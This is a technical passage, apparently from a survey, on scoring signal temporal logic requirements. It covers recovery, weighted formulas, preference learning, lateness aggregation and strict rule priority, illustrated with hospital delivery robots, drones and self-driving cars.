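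The score is therefore in metres. The first two corridors are each clear for 45 minutes, so the 50th largest reading is −0.5 and both fail with the same score. A corridor blocked for 11 minutes or for the whole hour would also score −0.5. Subtracting the threshold from the number of clear minutes, which the verdict requires anyway, gives a score in minutes. This score is 45 − 50 = −5 for both corridors, and it is negative exactly when the requirement fails. The sign of the published score also matches the verdict, except that a score of zero can occur whether the requirement holds or fails.

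Neither number distinguishes one long blockage from three short ones, since the requirement concerns only the total. Ordinary STL can limit the length of a single blockage. The formula G[0,49] F[0,10] clear requires that, from any minute up to 49, the corridor is clear again within 10 minutes, which holds for the short blockages but not for the long one. Ward staff who want to limit both the total and the longest blockage can join the two formulas with "and".

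The overrun passes C[0,59]^50 clear with a score of 1 because only five of its blocked minutes fall in the first hour. An engineer can catch it with G[0,60] C[0,59]^50 clear, which applies the limit to every hour that starts between minute 0 and minute 60. The hour starting at minute 50 contains all 20 blocked minutes.

Chen and colleagues also built a monitor that works while the readings come in. After each reading, it calculates the range of final scores that are still possible, and it stops when the whole range lies on one side of zero. In the corridor, failure is certain at the eleventh blocked minute, which is minute 20 for the long blockage and minute 50 for the short ones. The robot's supervisor would therefore learn of the failure half an hour earlier with the long blockage.

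They tested the monitor on simulations of a power network and of an artificial pancreas, a system that measures a patient's blood glucose and supplies insulin. One simulated patient's glucose rose above 180 mg/dL three times in a day, for 170, 130 and 80 minutes. The limit was a total of 360 minutes, a quarter of the day. The three episodes added up to 380 minutes, and the monitor reported the violation at about 20:55.

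For the power network, the monitor ended 92 of 100 simulations early and cut the simulation time from 5,370 to 2,975 seconds, while the monitoring itself took 200 seconds. For the pancreas, it saved about 1.5 seconds of simulation over 100 traces but took 92 seconds to run. The monitor therefore saves time overall only when the simulation is slow. With a real patient, it is useful because it warns early, and it is fast enough, since a day of readings takes less than a second to process.

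### Recovery and durability

After a blockage starts, a ward may want to know how soon the corridor is clear again and how long it then stays clear. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, call these recoverability and durability. For a requirement φ, a recovery limit α and a minimum duration β, they define

R(φ) = ¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ

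The formula holds if φ is false until some instant within α and then stays true for at least β. The recovery time is the time until that instant, which is zero if φ is already true at the start. The score is a pair of numbers. The first is α minus the recovery time, and the second is the time for which φ then holds, minus β.

With α = 10 and β = 20 minutes, timing starts at minute 10, when the first bed arrives. After the long blockage, the corridor is clear for 95 minutes, from minute 25 to the end of the record, so its pair is (10 − 15, 95 − 20) = (−5, 75). After the first short blockage, the corridor is clear for 15 minutes, from minute 15 through minute 29, so its pair is (10 − 5, 15 − 20) = (5, −5). The pairs distinguish a corridor that recovered five minutes too late from one that failed again five minutes too soon. Blockages and clear time after the hour count in full, and the 75 would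 be larger if the record were longer.

Chen and colleagues count only the first recovery, because a formula that accepted any later recovery would not specify which one to score. They also rejected forward time robustness as a measure of recovery time, because it is zero both when a corridor is clear now but blocked at the next reading and when it is blocked now but clear at the next. Their own count gives 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

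When the requirement is a deadline, the recovery time is the lateness. In run C, the medicine arrives at minute 35, so F[0,20] delivered is false for a request at minute 0 and first becomes true for a request at minute 15. The recovery time is 15 minutes for run C and 1 minute for run B. For run D, it is set to the length of the record. In Chen and colleagues' case study, a simulated drone had to begin a three-second hover over a rooftop within 65 seconds, and it was 4.2 seconds late. With a recovery limit of 4 seconds, the first number in its pair was −0.2.

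The score for a requirement that must hold throughout depends heavily on where the engineer puts "always". The same drone had to stay at least 1.5 metres from the nearest building for the whole flight and came too close several times. If "always" is inside R, the requirement recovers only after the last violation, which took 77.3 seconds. If "always" is outside, the score reflects the slowest single recovery, which took 4.25 seconds. In the corridor, the choice reverses the ranking of the two cases. With "always" outside, the slowest recovery takes 15 minutes for the long blockage and 5 minutes for the short ones. With "always" inside, the corridor must be clear for a full hour ahead, which first happens at minute 25 after the long blockage and at minute 55 with the short ones.

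Putting "always" outside also scores R from every minute, including clear minutes just before a blockage. Both corridors are clear at minute 9 but stay so for only one minute, which gives each an extra pair of (10, −19). The end of a record has the same effect. The drone never broke its height limit, yet it scored (4, −4) for that rule because at the last instant there was no time left to hold the limit for four seconds.

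R holds if both numbers in such a pair are positive and fails if both are negative, but Chen and colleagues' soundness theorem does not settle whether R holds when one is positive and the other negative. The signs also apply to R, not to the original duty. A corridor that recovers in 5 minutes and then stays clear for 30 gets two positive numbers, even though it was not clear for the whole hour.

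Chen and colleagues compare pairs by sign first. A pair with more positive and fewer negative numbers ranks higher, and Pareto dominance, which never ranks a pair above another if it is worse in either number, decides only between pairs that are equal in this respect. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), a follow-up to their work, uses the same order and points out that Pareto dominance alone would leave (1, 1) and (−1, 2) unranked, though the first meets both limits and the second recovers too late. Comparing signs first also places (1, 1) above (−1, 500), so a corridor that recovers a minute late and then stays clear for over eight hours ranks below one that only just meets both limits.

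Many pairs still cannot be ranked. Chen and colleagues give the example of (2, 5) and (3, 3), where the first is more durable and the second recovers sooner, and their score for a larger formula keeps both. The two corridors cannot be ranked either, since (−5, 75) and (5, −5) each have one positive and one negative number. Which is better depends on who needs the corridor. A resuscitation team that may come at any minute is better off with three short blockages, because it never waits more than five minutes. Porters who need 20 uninterrupted minutes to move a ward's beds are better off with one long blockage, because the short ones never leave them more than 15 within the hour.

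## Weighted signal temporal logic: stating and learning preferences over timing

Weighted signal temporal logic (wSTL) lets people like the porters and the resuscitation team write some of their preferences into a requirement as numbers. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta introduced it in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (2020), mainly for systems that cannot satisfy every requirement at once. In their example, a car has to reach its goal within seven steps, avoid a blocked area and stay in its lane, but every route either crosses the blocked area or leaves the lane. Most drivers would leave the lane, but plain STL cannot express that preference.

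The formulas of wSTL are those of STL with positive weights on four operators:

- In "and", weights on the parts express importance, since the robot must satisfy all of them.
- In "or", weights on the parts express priority, since any one of them will do.
- In "eventually", weights on the instants show when people would most like the event to happen.
- In "always", weights on the instants show when a violation would matter most.

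A formula such as F^w[0,20] delivered has one weight for each minute from 0 to 20. A missing weight counts as 1. The weights don't affect the verdict, so a medicine that arrives at minute 21 is late whatever the weights are.

The score follows the same recursion as spatial robustness, except for these four operators. Mehdipour and colleagues allow any way of combining their scores and weights, provided the result for "and" and "always" has the sign of the lowest score and the result for "or" and "eventually" has the sign of the highest. This is enough for soundness but leaves open how the weights change the size of a score, and researchers use two different rules for that.

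### Two weighting rules

The original rule divides each weight by the sum of the weights to get each part's share. It then multiplies the part's score by a factor that depends on the operator and on whether the part is satisfied.

| Operator | Factor for a satisfied part | Factor for a violated part | Score of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and", "always" | 1 − share | share | lowest product |
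| "or", "eventually" | share | 1 − share | highest product |

The part with the larger weight should be more likely to determine the score. The score of an "and" is the lowest product, so an important part needs a small factor when its own score is positive and a large one when it is negative. The reverse holds for an "or".

Mehdipour and colleagues give the example of a signal that must stay above 1 for a time, with weight 4, and below 3 for a time, with weight 2. The limits' shares of the total weight are 2/3 and 1/3. If the signal meets both limits with a margin of 0.25, the first limit determines the score, which is 0.25 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.083. If the signal breaks both by 0.25, the first limit again determines the score, which is −0.25 × 2/3 = −0.167.

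Later papers often use a simpler rule, which multiplies each score by its weight and then takes the minimum or maximum. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule. One advantage is that weights of 1 give ordinary spatial robustness. Under the original rule, by contrast, a bed that leaves the corridor half a metre too narrow for one minute of the hour scores only −0.5/60 = −0.008 with equal weights, because each minute gets 1/60 of the weight.

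But the plain product matches the intended meaning of the weights in only two of the four cases. For a satisfied "and", the two limits above give 4 × 0.25 = 1 and 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the less important limit determines the score, and a planner built to raise the score will prioritize the wrong limit.

Multiplying by the weights also fails when an "or" is violated. Suppose a robot must take a medicine either to the bedside, with weight 10, or to the nurses' station, with weight 1. It has done neither, and both conditions score −3. The plain products are −30 and −3. The larger one, for the nurses' station, sets the score, so a planner that improves the score in small steps moves the robot there. The original rule gives −3 × 1/11 = −0.27 for the bedside and −3 × 10/11 = −2.7 for the station, so the robot moves towards the bedside, as the weights were meant to ensure. "Eventually" works like "or",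 so the same reversal affects missed deadlines.

Silano, Caballero and colleagues (2025) give both rules in *A Signal Temporal Logic Approach for Task-Based Coordination of Multi-Aerial Systems* and plan with the original one. In their simulation, three drones inspect a wind turbine. Avoiding obstacles has weight 4, keeping the drones apart 3, staying in the workspace 2, and each inspection task and the return home 1. They report safer paths with these weights than without them. If the planner had simply multiplied clearance by its weight, it would have counted each metre from an obstacle as four, which is a reason to fly closer.

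The original rule has a defect in continuous time, where it divides by the integral of the weights instead of their sum. The "share" then depends on the unit of time. For a 20-minute window with equal weights, it is 1/20 in minutes but 3 in hours. If a missed delivery has a reading of −1 throughout, its score in hours is (1 − 3) × (−1) = 2, which is positive even though the delivery was missed. Counting time in steps and dividing by the sum avoids this.

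### Weights on the minutes of a deadline

Suppose the ward would like its medicines early as well as on time. It keeps the duty F[0,20] delivered and gives minute t the weight 21 − t, so the weights fall from 21 at minute 0 to 1 at minute 20. To leave out distance for now, let "delivered" score +1 while the medicine is at the bedside and −1 while it is not. The last column of the table uses a 60-minute interval instead, with weights falling from 61 to 1.

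| Run | Arrival | [0,20], plain product | [0,20], original rule | [0,60], plain product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | minute 15 | 6 | 0.03 | 46 |
| B | minute 21 | −1 | −0.91 | 40 |
| C | minute 35 | −1 | −0.91 | 26 |
| D | never | −1 | −0.91 | −1 |

Over the original interval, the weights favour early delivery. Run A scores 6 with plain products, and a delivery at minute 5 would score 16. But the weights cannot rank the misses. The formula has no weight for minute 35, and in runs B, C and D the medicine is absent at all 21 minutes of the interval, so any score that uses only those readings must be the same for all three.

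The wider interval gives the ranking the ward wants, from A down to D. However, B and C now have positive scores because they meet the new formula's 60-minute deadline. A delivery at exactly minute 20 scores 41, so the ward could treat any lower score as late. Subtracting 41 then gives 5, −1 and −15 for the three deliveries that arrived, which is lateness with the sign reversed. But the 20-minute deadline is then in the subtraction rather than the formula, so the soundness theorem no longer covers it.

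Joining the two formulas with "and" restores the original deadline, but it also restores the tie between runs B and C. Both score −1 because the missed 20-minute deadline determines the minimum, regardless of how early the medicine came within the hour.

With the first section's distance predicate and its half-metre tolerance, the weights multiply distances in metres. A medicine put exactly in place at minute 15 scores 6 × 0.5 = 3. One that arrives at minute 9 and stays a quarter of a metre off also scores 12 × 0.25 = 3. The score is in neither metres nor minutes, and it no longer guarantees how far a medicine can be moved and stay within the tolerance, since moving the first one by 60 centimetres would put it outside.

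The weights also don't correct the perverse ranking from the first section, where the delivery that came a minute late ranks below the one that never came. Minute 20 determines the scores of all three robots in that section and has weight 1, so their plain-product scores are the same as without weights.

*Geometric Controller Synthesis for Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic* (Malik, 2026) starts a separate clock at each event, which suits a deadline that runs from a nurse's request. However, each "eventually" has a single weight for its whole time window, and that weight multiplies a spatial score, so deliveries at minutes 2 and 20 score the same if they are equally well placed.

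Mehdipour and colleagues intend the general definition for any score built by this kind of recursion, whatever its units, which would include time robustness. A weight could then make a minute's delay to one medicine count twice as much as a minute's delay to another. But a time robustness of zero stays zero under any weight, so run B would still tie with a delivery at minute 20 when the log is in whole minutes.

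They also weight an average instead of a minimum or maximum. For a satisfied "eventually", this score adds up the positive readings, each multiplied by its instant's share of the total weight. They test it on three signals that each reach 1 at one of four steps and 0.5 at another. Without weights, all three score 0.375. With weights that halve at each step, the score is 0.666 if the 1 comes at the first step, 0.300 at the second and 0.133 at the last. If the weights shrink by only a tenth at each step, the scores are 0.420, 0.367 and 0.330. The rate at which the weights shrink therefore sets how strongly the score rewards promptness. It has no effect on runs B, C and D, because their readings are all −1 and any weighted average of them is also −1.

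For the corridor, the ward might give the last ten minutes of the hour a weight of 3, because a patient is due to leave for theatre then, and every other minute a weight of 1. If each minute's score is multiplied by its weight, the long blockage scores −0.5 and the three short ones score −1.5, because the third short blockage falls in the last ten minutes. "Always" still takes only the single worst minute, so no weights on the minutes can express the resuscitation team's objection, which is to how long a blockage lasts, not when it happens.

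### Learning weights from choices

A nurse may not know what weight minute 15 should have, but can probably say which of two deliveries was better. Karagulle and colleagues point out that end users find the weights hard to interpret, and their 2023 method infers the weights from such choices. It takes a formula that states the rules and a list of pairs of runs, with the preferred run marked in each, and looks for positive weights that give the preferred run the higher score in as many pairs as possible. If a nurse prefers a delivery at minute 5 to one at minute 12, and minute 12 to minute 18, the weights 21 − t would order both pairs correctly, as would any others that decrease over time.

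Multiplying all the outermost weights by the same number changes no ranking, so the search can be limited to weights between 0 and 1. The best weights are hard to find because the count of correctly ordered pairs jumps as the weights change. Karagulle and colleagues tried 1,000 random sets of weights and, as an alternative, used gradient-based optimization on a smoothed version of the problem.

Positive weights don't change the safety verdict because they cannot change a score's sign. A run that breaks the rules has a negative score and one that follows them has a positive score, whatever people chose. But a rule that a car must stop completely requires its speed to be exactly zero, so the best possible score is 0 and all compliant runs tie. The researchers replaced this condition with a flag worth +∞ when the car has stopped and −∞ when it has not, which leaves the rest of the formula to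 rank the compliant runs.

They tested the method with eight participants aged 25 to 35 and two simulated scenes, a stop sign and a pedestrian on a crossing. For each scene, the participants chose the run they preferred in each of 50 pairs. All the runs obeyed the traffic rule. The learner trained on 35 pairs and predicted the choices in the other 15, with ten random splits per person. The baselines were a support vector machine, a standard classifier, and a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the probability that a person prefers one item to another. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method ordered correctly.

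| Method | Stop sign, training | Stop sign, test | Pedestrian, training | Pedestrian, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula, random search | 81.2 | 77.0 | 91.5 | 91.4 |
| Weighted formula, slope-following | 80.2 | 72.4 | too slow | too slow |
| Bradley–Terry | 82.7 | 75.7 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Support vector machine | 78.9 | 76.7 | 88.3 | 88.7 |

With eight people, the 0.3-percentage-point lead at the stop sign means little, and the 2.7-point lead at the crossing is suggestive at best. People's inconsistency also limits what any method can predict. They answered the stop-sign questions twice, and all the methods did worse on participants whose answers changed more.

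The safety test separates the methods much more clearly, though it used one participant's data. When trained only on lawful runs and tested on pairs of one lawful and one unlawful run, Bradley–Terry ranked the lawful run higher in 40 percent of cases and the support vector machine in 31 percent. When the training included 50 mixed pairs, they reached 87 and 100 percent, respectively. The weighted formula scored 100 percent both times because its construction guarantees that result, but only for rules written into the formula.

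### Exact learning and race results

Random search may miss the best weights. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) turn the search into a mixed-integer linear program. Nested weights multiply one another, so the problem is not linear as first written. To make it linear, they first remove every part of the calculation whose sign differs from the final score's, since no weights could make such a part determine the score. The remaining values share a sign, so the program can use logarithms of their sizes, which turn the products into sums.

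Their robot experiment had no human participants. The robot had to visit region A or B, then go to C, while avoiding an unsafe area. They made up preferences for five pairs of routes, then reversed one preference, and then all five. The learned weights produced a different route each time. This shows that the method responds to small changes in the data, but not that it captures anyone's preferences.

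The second experiment used Formula 1 races at Monza. The five parts of the formula covered laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car in front, lap times and pit stops. Karagulle and colleagues used the program to learn weights from the final rankings of 2021, 2022 and 2024, then tested them on the 2025 race. They left out the 2023 race because a false start had shortened it. The baseline was random search, averaged over 1,000 repetitions. The table gives the percentage of pairs of cars in the right order.

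| Cars | Formula | Random search, training | Random search, test | Integer program, training | Integer program, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only | full | 86.7 | 82.5 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| Finishers only | without lap times | 86.7 | 82.5 | 93.9 | 81.7 |
| All cars | full | 81.2 | 78.8 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| All cars | without lap times | 81.3 | 78.9 | 90.2 | 64.7 |

The integer program fits the training races better in all four rows, but it predicts the new race better in only one. In the last row it overfits badly, though the only change to the formula was dropping one part. A ward that learned weights from last year's deliveries would need to check them on this year's before letting a robot use them.

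### Preferences that no weights can express

Some preferences can't be learned from any number of people's choices, because no weights can express them. Suppose a patient sleeps until minute 10, and the nurse would rather have the medicine at minute 12 than at minute 5. If "delivered" stays true once the medicine arrives, no weights on F[0,20] delivered can produce this ranking. The maximum for the earlier delivery includes every value that counts for the later one, so the earlier delivery never scores lower. If the robot logs a momentary handover instead, a larger weight on minute 12 produces the ranking with the same deadline.

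Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) study this limit in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*. In their example, four runs satisfy two requirements joined with "and". The runs' margins are 8, 2, 1/2 and 1/8 on the first requirement, and the reverse on the second. Four runs have 24 possible rankings, but adjusting the weights produces only seven of them. Joining the formula with "or" to a copy that has its own weights makes all 24 possible. Using "and" instead adds the same number of weights but no new rankings.

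Two formulas that always give the same verdict can differ in which preferences they can fit. When a learned formula disagrees with a nurse's choices, the nurse may have been inconsistent, or the formula may have been unable to fit those choices. Karagulle and colleagues give a test that can certify that a formula can produce every ranking of a given set of runs. No formula passes this test if some of the runs comply and others do not, because the weights can never rank a violating run above a compliant one.

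### What people like and what they owe

In the driving study, the formula specifies what the car must do, and the weights represent what people prefer within those limits. Karagulle and colleagues mention that drivers sometimes prefer to roll slowly through a stop sign, which is illegal. If a participant chose such a run over a full stop, no weights could satisfy that choice, so the learner would leave it unsatisfied. The person who writes the formula therefore decides what is required and what is left to preference, and the participants' choices cannot change that division.

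This division works well while the robot can still comply. Once the deadline has passed, every remaining option violates the duty, and the ward needs to know which violation is worse for the patient. The weights are now used to decide what the robot owes, although the people who supplied them compared only runs that complied. With plain products, the weights can even produce the wrong ranking, as they did for the bedside and the nurses' station.

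A ward could instead show nurses pairs of late deliveries and learn from their choices, using a formula with a longer window. The choices would still not reveal the nurses' reasons. A nurse might prefer a painkiller at minute 35 to one at minute 21 because minute 21 falls in the middle of a shift handover, while the patient would prefer minute 21. The questions "Which would you prefer?" and "Which delay wrongs the patient more?" produce data in the same form, so the learned weights do not show which one was asked. The race data are even weaker evidence of a duty, because a finishing order does not record what anyone wanted or owed.

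### Setting weights and moving them to another ward

Even when everyone agrees on what the weights should express, their values are hard to choose and hard to reuse in another formula. Under the original rule, a weight's effect depends on the other weights in the formula. Two satisfied requirements with weights 4 and 2 have factors of 1/3 and 2/3, a ratio of 2. If an engineer adds a third requirement with weight 6, the first two factors become 2/3 and 5/6, and the ratio falls to 1.25, even though their weights are the same.

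Plain products keep the ratio, but they depend on the scale of each predicate. Suppose a medicine must be within half a metre of its place in one ward and within a metre in another. A perfectly placed medicine then scores twice as much in the second ward, so a weight that balanced it against a clear corridor in the first ward no longer balances the two. Karagulle and colleagues rescaled every race signal to run from 0 to 1 within each year to avoid such distortions.

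The learned weights also depend on which cases are in the data. When the race data included only finishers, Karagulle and colleagues found that starting position was the most important part of the formula and completed laps the least. When the data also included cars that did not finish, lap times came first and completed laps second. They treat the size of a weight as a measure of importance, but with plain products a large weight makes a satisfied requirement less likely to determine the score, so these rankings should be interpreted with care.

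Weights on individual instants are the hardest to transfer. At one-minute steps, a 20-minute window has 21 of them, and a 35-minute window needs 15 more that nobody has learned. Collecting more choices is difficult because even 50 pairs could overwhelm a participant, as Karagulle and colleagues found. A single discount factor, like the one in Mehdipour and colleagues' average, is easier to transfer, but a factor that suits a painkiller may penalize delay far too little for adrenaline. If the ward already knew how harm grows with delay, it could set the weights from that function instead of learning them. Ranking requirements strictly, as Halder and colleagues do for traffic rules, avoids numerical weights between requirements but does not determine how much better minute 5 is than minute 15.

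## Several late tasks at once, and lateness beside other faults

A ward robot usually has several deliveries to make. When it can't make them all on time, its planner needs an aggregation rule to combine the separate scores into a single judgement of the whole set. The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of score because it determines which patient waits. The table applies four rules to minutes of tardiness.

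| Minutes late | Largest delay | Total | Average | Number late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patients, 15 and 1 | 15 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Two patients, 15 and 14 | 15 | 29 | 14.5 | 2 |
| Thirty patients, 1 each | 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| One patient 30, twenty-nine on time | 30 | 30 | 1 | 1 |

Taking the minimum of the scores, as STL does for "and" and "always", counts only the largest delay, so the first two rows get the same score. If one medicine will inevitably be 15 minutes late, the robot can deliver the other 14 minutes late without lowering its score, even if it could have delivered it only one minute late. A simple fix is to compare the second-largest delays whenever the largest are equal.

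The total distinguishes those two rows but not the last two, since thirty delays of one minute add up to the same total as one delay of thirty minutes. A planner that minimises the total will delay thirty patients by a minute each to save another patient 31 minutes, but not to save that patient 29. It also favours quick jobs. Suppose two deliveries are already due, and one takes 2 minutes and the other 20. Making the quick one first gives delays of 2 and 22 minutes, a total of 24, while the other order gives 20 and 22, a total of 42. If quick requests keep coming in, the robot keeps putting them first, and a patient at the far end of the building could wait for hours.

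For a fixed set of deliveries, average lateness leads to the same plan as total lateness. The two can differ when a ward compares shifts with different numbers of deliveries. One 30-minute delay gives an average of 3 minutes over ten deliveries, but 1 minute over thirty. A ward could therefore lower its average by giving the robot more easy errands, without any late patient getting their medicine sooner.

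### What the minimum hides and what the average dilutes

Buyukkocak and Aksaray use two signals to show how the minimum masks some violations. Each signal must stay above a threshold for 46 steps, from step 15 to step 60. One is below the threshold for the last nine of these steps, and the other is below it for both the first nine and the last nine. They then also require the signal to fall to another level at some step from 75 to 120. The signal with fewer violations does this on time, and the other is four steps late.

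| Signal and requirements | Forward time robustness | Averaged relaxation score |
|---|---|---|
| Better signal, first requirement only | same negative value in all four rows | 9/46 ≈ 0.20 |
| Worse signal, first requirement only | same | 18/46 ≈ 0.39 |
| Better signal, both requirements | same | 9/92 ≈ 0.10 |
| Worse signal, both requirements | same | 11/46 ≈ 0.24 |

In both cases, the violation that the two signals share determines the time robustness, so the extra nine steps and the four-step delay don't change it. The relaxation score, which averages over requirements joined with "and", ranks the better signal first both times.

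But the same numbers also show the weakness of averaging. The worse signal breaks one requirement in the second row and two in the fourth, yet its score improves from 0.39 to 0.24 because the second violation is milder than the first. In a starker example from Halder and colleagues, one requirement has a score of −100 and another just holds with a score of 0.1, and one of the averaging measures gives −50 for the pair. With a few more satisfied requirements, the serious violation would look minor.

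Averaging the time robustness over an interval, instead of taking the lowest value, doesn't help much either. Buyukkocak and Aksaray point out that if a signal leaves the required region and never returns, each instant's value depends on how long the mission continues afterwards. The average can then be as low as the length of the record allows.

### Pricing each violation

Another approach gives every norm a weight, so that the planner can add up violations of different kinds. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) do this for a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*. They write each norm as a formula in linear temporal logic, which has "always" and "eventually" but no clock times. At every time step the robot either keeps or suspends each norm. Suspending a norm adds its weight to the total penalty, and penalties count for 1 percent less with each later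 step.

The robot has four norms. Keeping the rooms clean has weight 1, not talking to people while they are speaking has weight 5, avoiding damage to itself has weight 200, and not letting humans be injured has weight 40,000. Three of their scenarios show how the prices work:

- A puddle would damage the robot but will evaporate in three steps. Waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 and vacuuming costs 200, so the robot waits.
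- Broken glass would damage the robot and injure a person who walks in, which has a probability of 0.125 per step. Ignoring the glass for one step costs 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up for 200.
- The glass is there again, but the robot can warn the person, who is probably on the phone. Interrupting the call costs 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96 on average, and leaving the glass there forever costs 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up.

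The last case depends on the discount. With a weight of w and a discount factor of γ, suspending a norm forever costs w/(1 − γ), which is 100 for the cleaning norm when γ is 0.99. If γ were 0.999, it would cost 1,000, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. Whether the robot ever obeys the cleaning norm therefore depends on a parameter that Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced to keep the costs finite. They say that the validity of discounting future wrongs is debatable, and they mention the average cost per step over an infinite future as an alternative. Any temporary violation would then cost nothing, so medicine that came 15 minutes late would count as on time.

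A ward could score late medicines this way by writing the duty as "whenever the medicine is due, it is at the bedside". Each minute past the deadline then adds a penalty of w. With γ = 0.99 and discounting from the deadline, the total is 14.0w for a 15-minute delay, 26.0w for a 30-minute delay and 100w for a medicine that never arrives. The penalty for never arriving is therefore finite and doesn't depend on when the record ends. But the later minutes of a long wait add less than the early ones. If thirty deadlines fall at the same moment, thirty one-minute delays add up to 30w, so the planner would choose to make one patient wait thirty minutes, for 26.0w.

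The method's running time and memory use also grow exponentially with the number of norms, so in practice a robot with forty patients could not have a separate norm for each.

### Strict priority

When rules carry numerical penalties, any rule can eventually be outweighed unless the weights are far enough apart. In the vacuum robot's case, the penalty for breaking the cleaning norm never exceeds 100, so it can never outweigh the penalty of 200 for damage. Strict priority makes such a ranking explicit. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) gives each rule both a weight and a priority level. The planner adds up weighted penalties within a level, but satisfying lower-level rules can never justify violating a higher-level one.

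One example is a shopping robot whose user wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one, and its rule against stealing has a higher priority than its rule to bring everything. It buys the glasses and leaves the watch. When the user asks why it bought the glasses, it answers that it could have bought only the watch instead, which would have been just as good and wouldn't have broken a more important rule. A nurse who got a similar answer from a robot on a ward would learn that its choice between two patients was arbitrary.

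The penalty for breaking a rule in this later system is the number of objects for which the rule fails, not the number of time steps, so two missing items carry twice the penalty of one. If the objects were patients and the rule were "deliver by the deadline", the penalty would be the number of missed deadlines, and a minute's delay would count as much as an hour's.

Halder and colleagues rank their rules for self-driving cars in a strict order and compare plans lexicographically. The planner compares violations of the top rule first, and moves to the next rule only if they are equal. With exact measurements, violations are almost never equal. Suppose adrenaline ranks above a painkiller. One plan brings the adrenaline 50 seconds late and the painkiller two hours late. Another brings the adrenaline 51 seconds late and the painkiller on time. The strict order selects the first plan, which leaves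 one patient in pain for two hours so that another gets adrenaline one second sooner.

Grouping violations into severity bands reduces this problem. If the bands for adrenaline are a minute wide, delays of 50 and 51 seconds count as equal, so the plans are ranked by the painkiller's delay. However, delays of 5 and 55 seconds also count as equal, so the robot may delay the adrenaline by another 50 seconds to improve the painkiller's delivery by one band. Delays of 60 and 61 seconds fall in different bands, so one extra second of adrenaline delay can still outweigh any improvement in lower-priority tasks.

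The bands also make the problem easier to compute. A single number can represent a lexicographic order if each rule has finitely many levels, which is not possible in general for an exact order on continuous quantities. Halder and colleagues give each rule its own group of binary digits in one integer, with the top rule's digits first. In their example of a car passing a broken-down vehicle, avoiding a collision has one violation band and needs one digit, making progress has six and needs three, and staying in lane has three and needs two. The integer is therefore 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane.

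| Route | Collision | Progress | Lane | Integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Keeps to the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

Progress and lane violations add up to at most 27, so they can never outweigh a collision. The route that gets furthest would win with exact measurements, even though it never returns to the lane. Bands remove its small lead in progress, so the route that returns to the lane wins under the lane rule.

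How much the bands distort the exact order depends on their number. In one test with eight ranked rules and five bands each, the banded plan broke the second rule more than necessary, which let it satisfy the third. Across 10,000 random scenarios, the excess violation fell as the number of bands rose, and a limited number of bands was enough to come close to the exact optimum.

The usual way to plan with strict priorities is to optimise the top rule, fix the result as a constraint, and repeat for the next rule. On 1,750 traffic scenarios with twelve rules, this took 4.9 seconds on average and found no feasible plan in 51.3 percent of cases. The integer method took 0.38 seconds and gave nearly identical results where both worked. Its top two rules, which cover the car's physical limits and collisions, were pass or fail. The other ten had 31 violation bands each, so the judgement fits into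 52 bits.

### One number for lateness and distance

A delivery can be late and also end up in the wrong place. The measure with which Halder and colleagues scored the depth and length of a violation together can be applied to a deadline as well. For a predicate with function μ, its score at step k is

± the largest value of (w × τ/K + |μ at step k+τ|)

where τ ranges over the steps for which the predicate keeps its truth value, and K is the length of the planning horizon. The sign is positive if the predicate is true at step k and negative if it is false. The weight w is the penalty for a violation that lasts the whole horizon, in the predicate's own units. If a ward doubles the length of its record and leaves w the same, each minute therefore counts half as much.

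In their traffic tests, w and K are both 15, so each additional 0.2-second step outside the lane counts as much as a metre of distance from it. They use the same weight for every predicate, including those about speed. They acknowledge that the predicates have very different ranges and leave rescaling to future work.

For the four deliveries, suppose "delivered" is worth +1 when true and −1 when false, and w = K = 60. Runs B, C and D score −1, −15 and −41, and a delivery at minute 20 scores 41. The added 1 removes the tie at zero that time robustness has in whole minutes, so each late delivery's score is its lateness with the sign reversed. Run D's score still depends on when the record ends.

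The weight has to be large when distances are in metres. The table gives scores on a 60-minute record for the three robots from the first section, which were 54, 3 and 10 metres from the bed at the deadline.

| Penalty per further minute | One minute late | Waits at the door | Never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (spatial robustness) | −53.5 | −2.5 | −9.5 |
| 1 metre (w = 60) | −53.5 | −16.5 | −49.5 |
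| 4 metres (w = 240) | −53.5 | −58.5 | −169.5 |

Only the last row gives the order a patient would choose. The right weight depends on how fast the robots travel, since a fast robot can be far away and still nearly on time.

The same paper compares this measure with ten others: spatial robustness, three kinds of time robustness, the two duration measures, a smoothed minimum and three averaging measures. In the example with the broken-down vehicle, the researchers drew 21 possible routes at each of two moments and checked which measures gave different routes different scores. While the car was out of its lane, spatial robustness gave the same score to all eleven routes that turned back towards it. Combined time robustness distinguished only the three routes that got the car fully back into the lane. The new measure distinguished the routes well, but so did duration-severity and one of the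 averaging measures.

They then planned a drive across a busy intersection, where the car had to make way for an ambulance. With combined time robustness, the car drove off the road and did not return. With the other measures they show, it moved aside and came back. The two driving examples suggest that a planner shouldn't score a fault by time alone if the fault also varies in severity, but they can't establish which measure is best.

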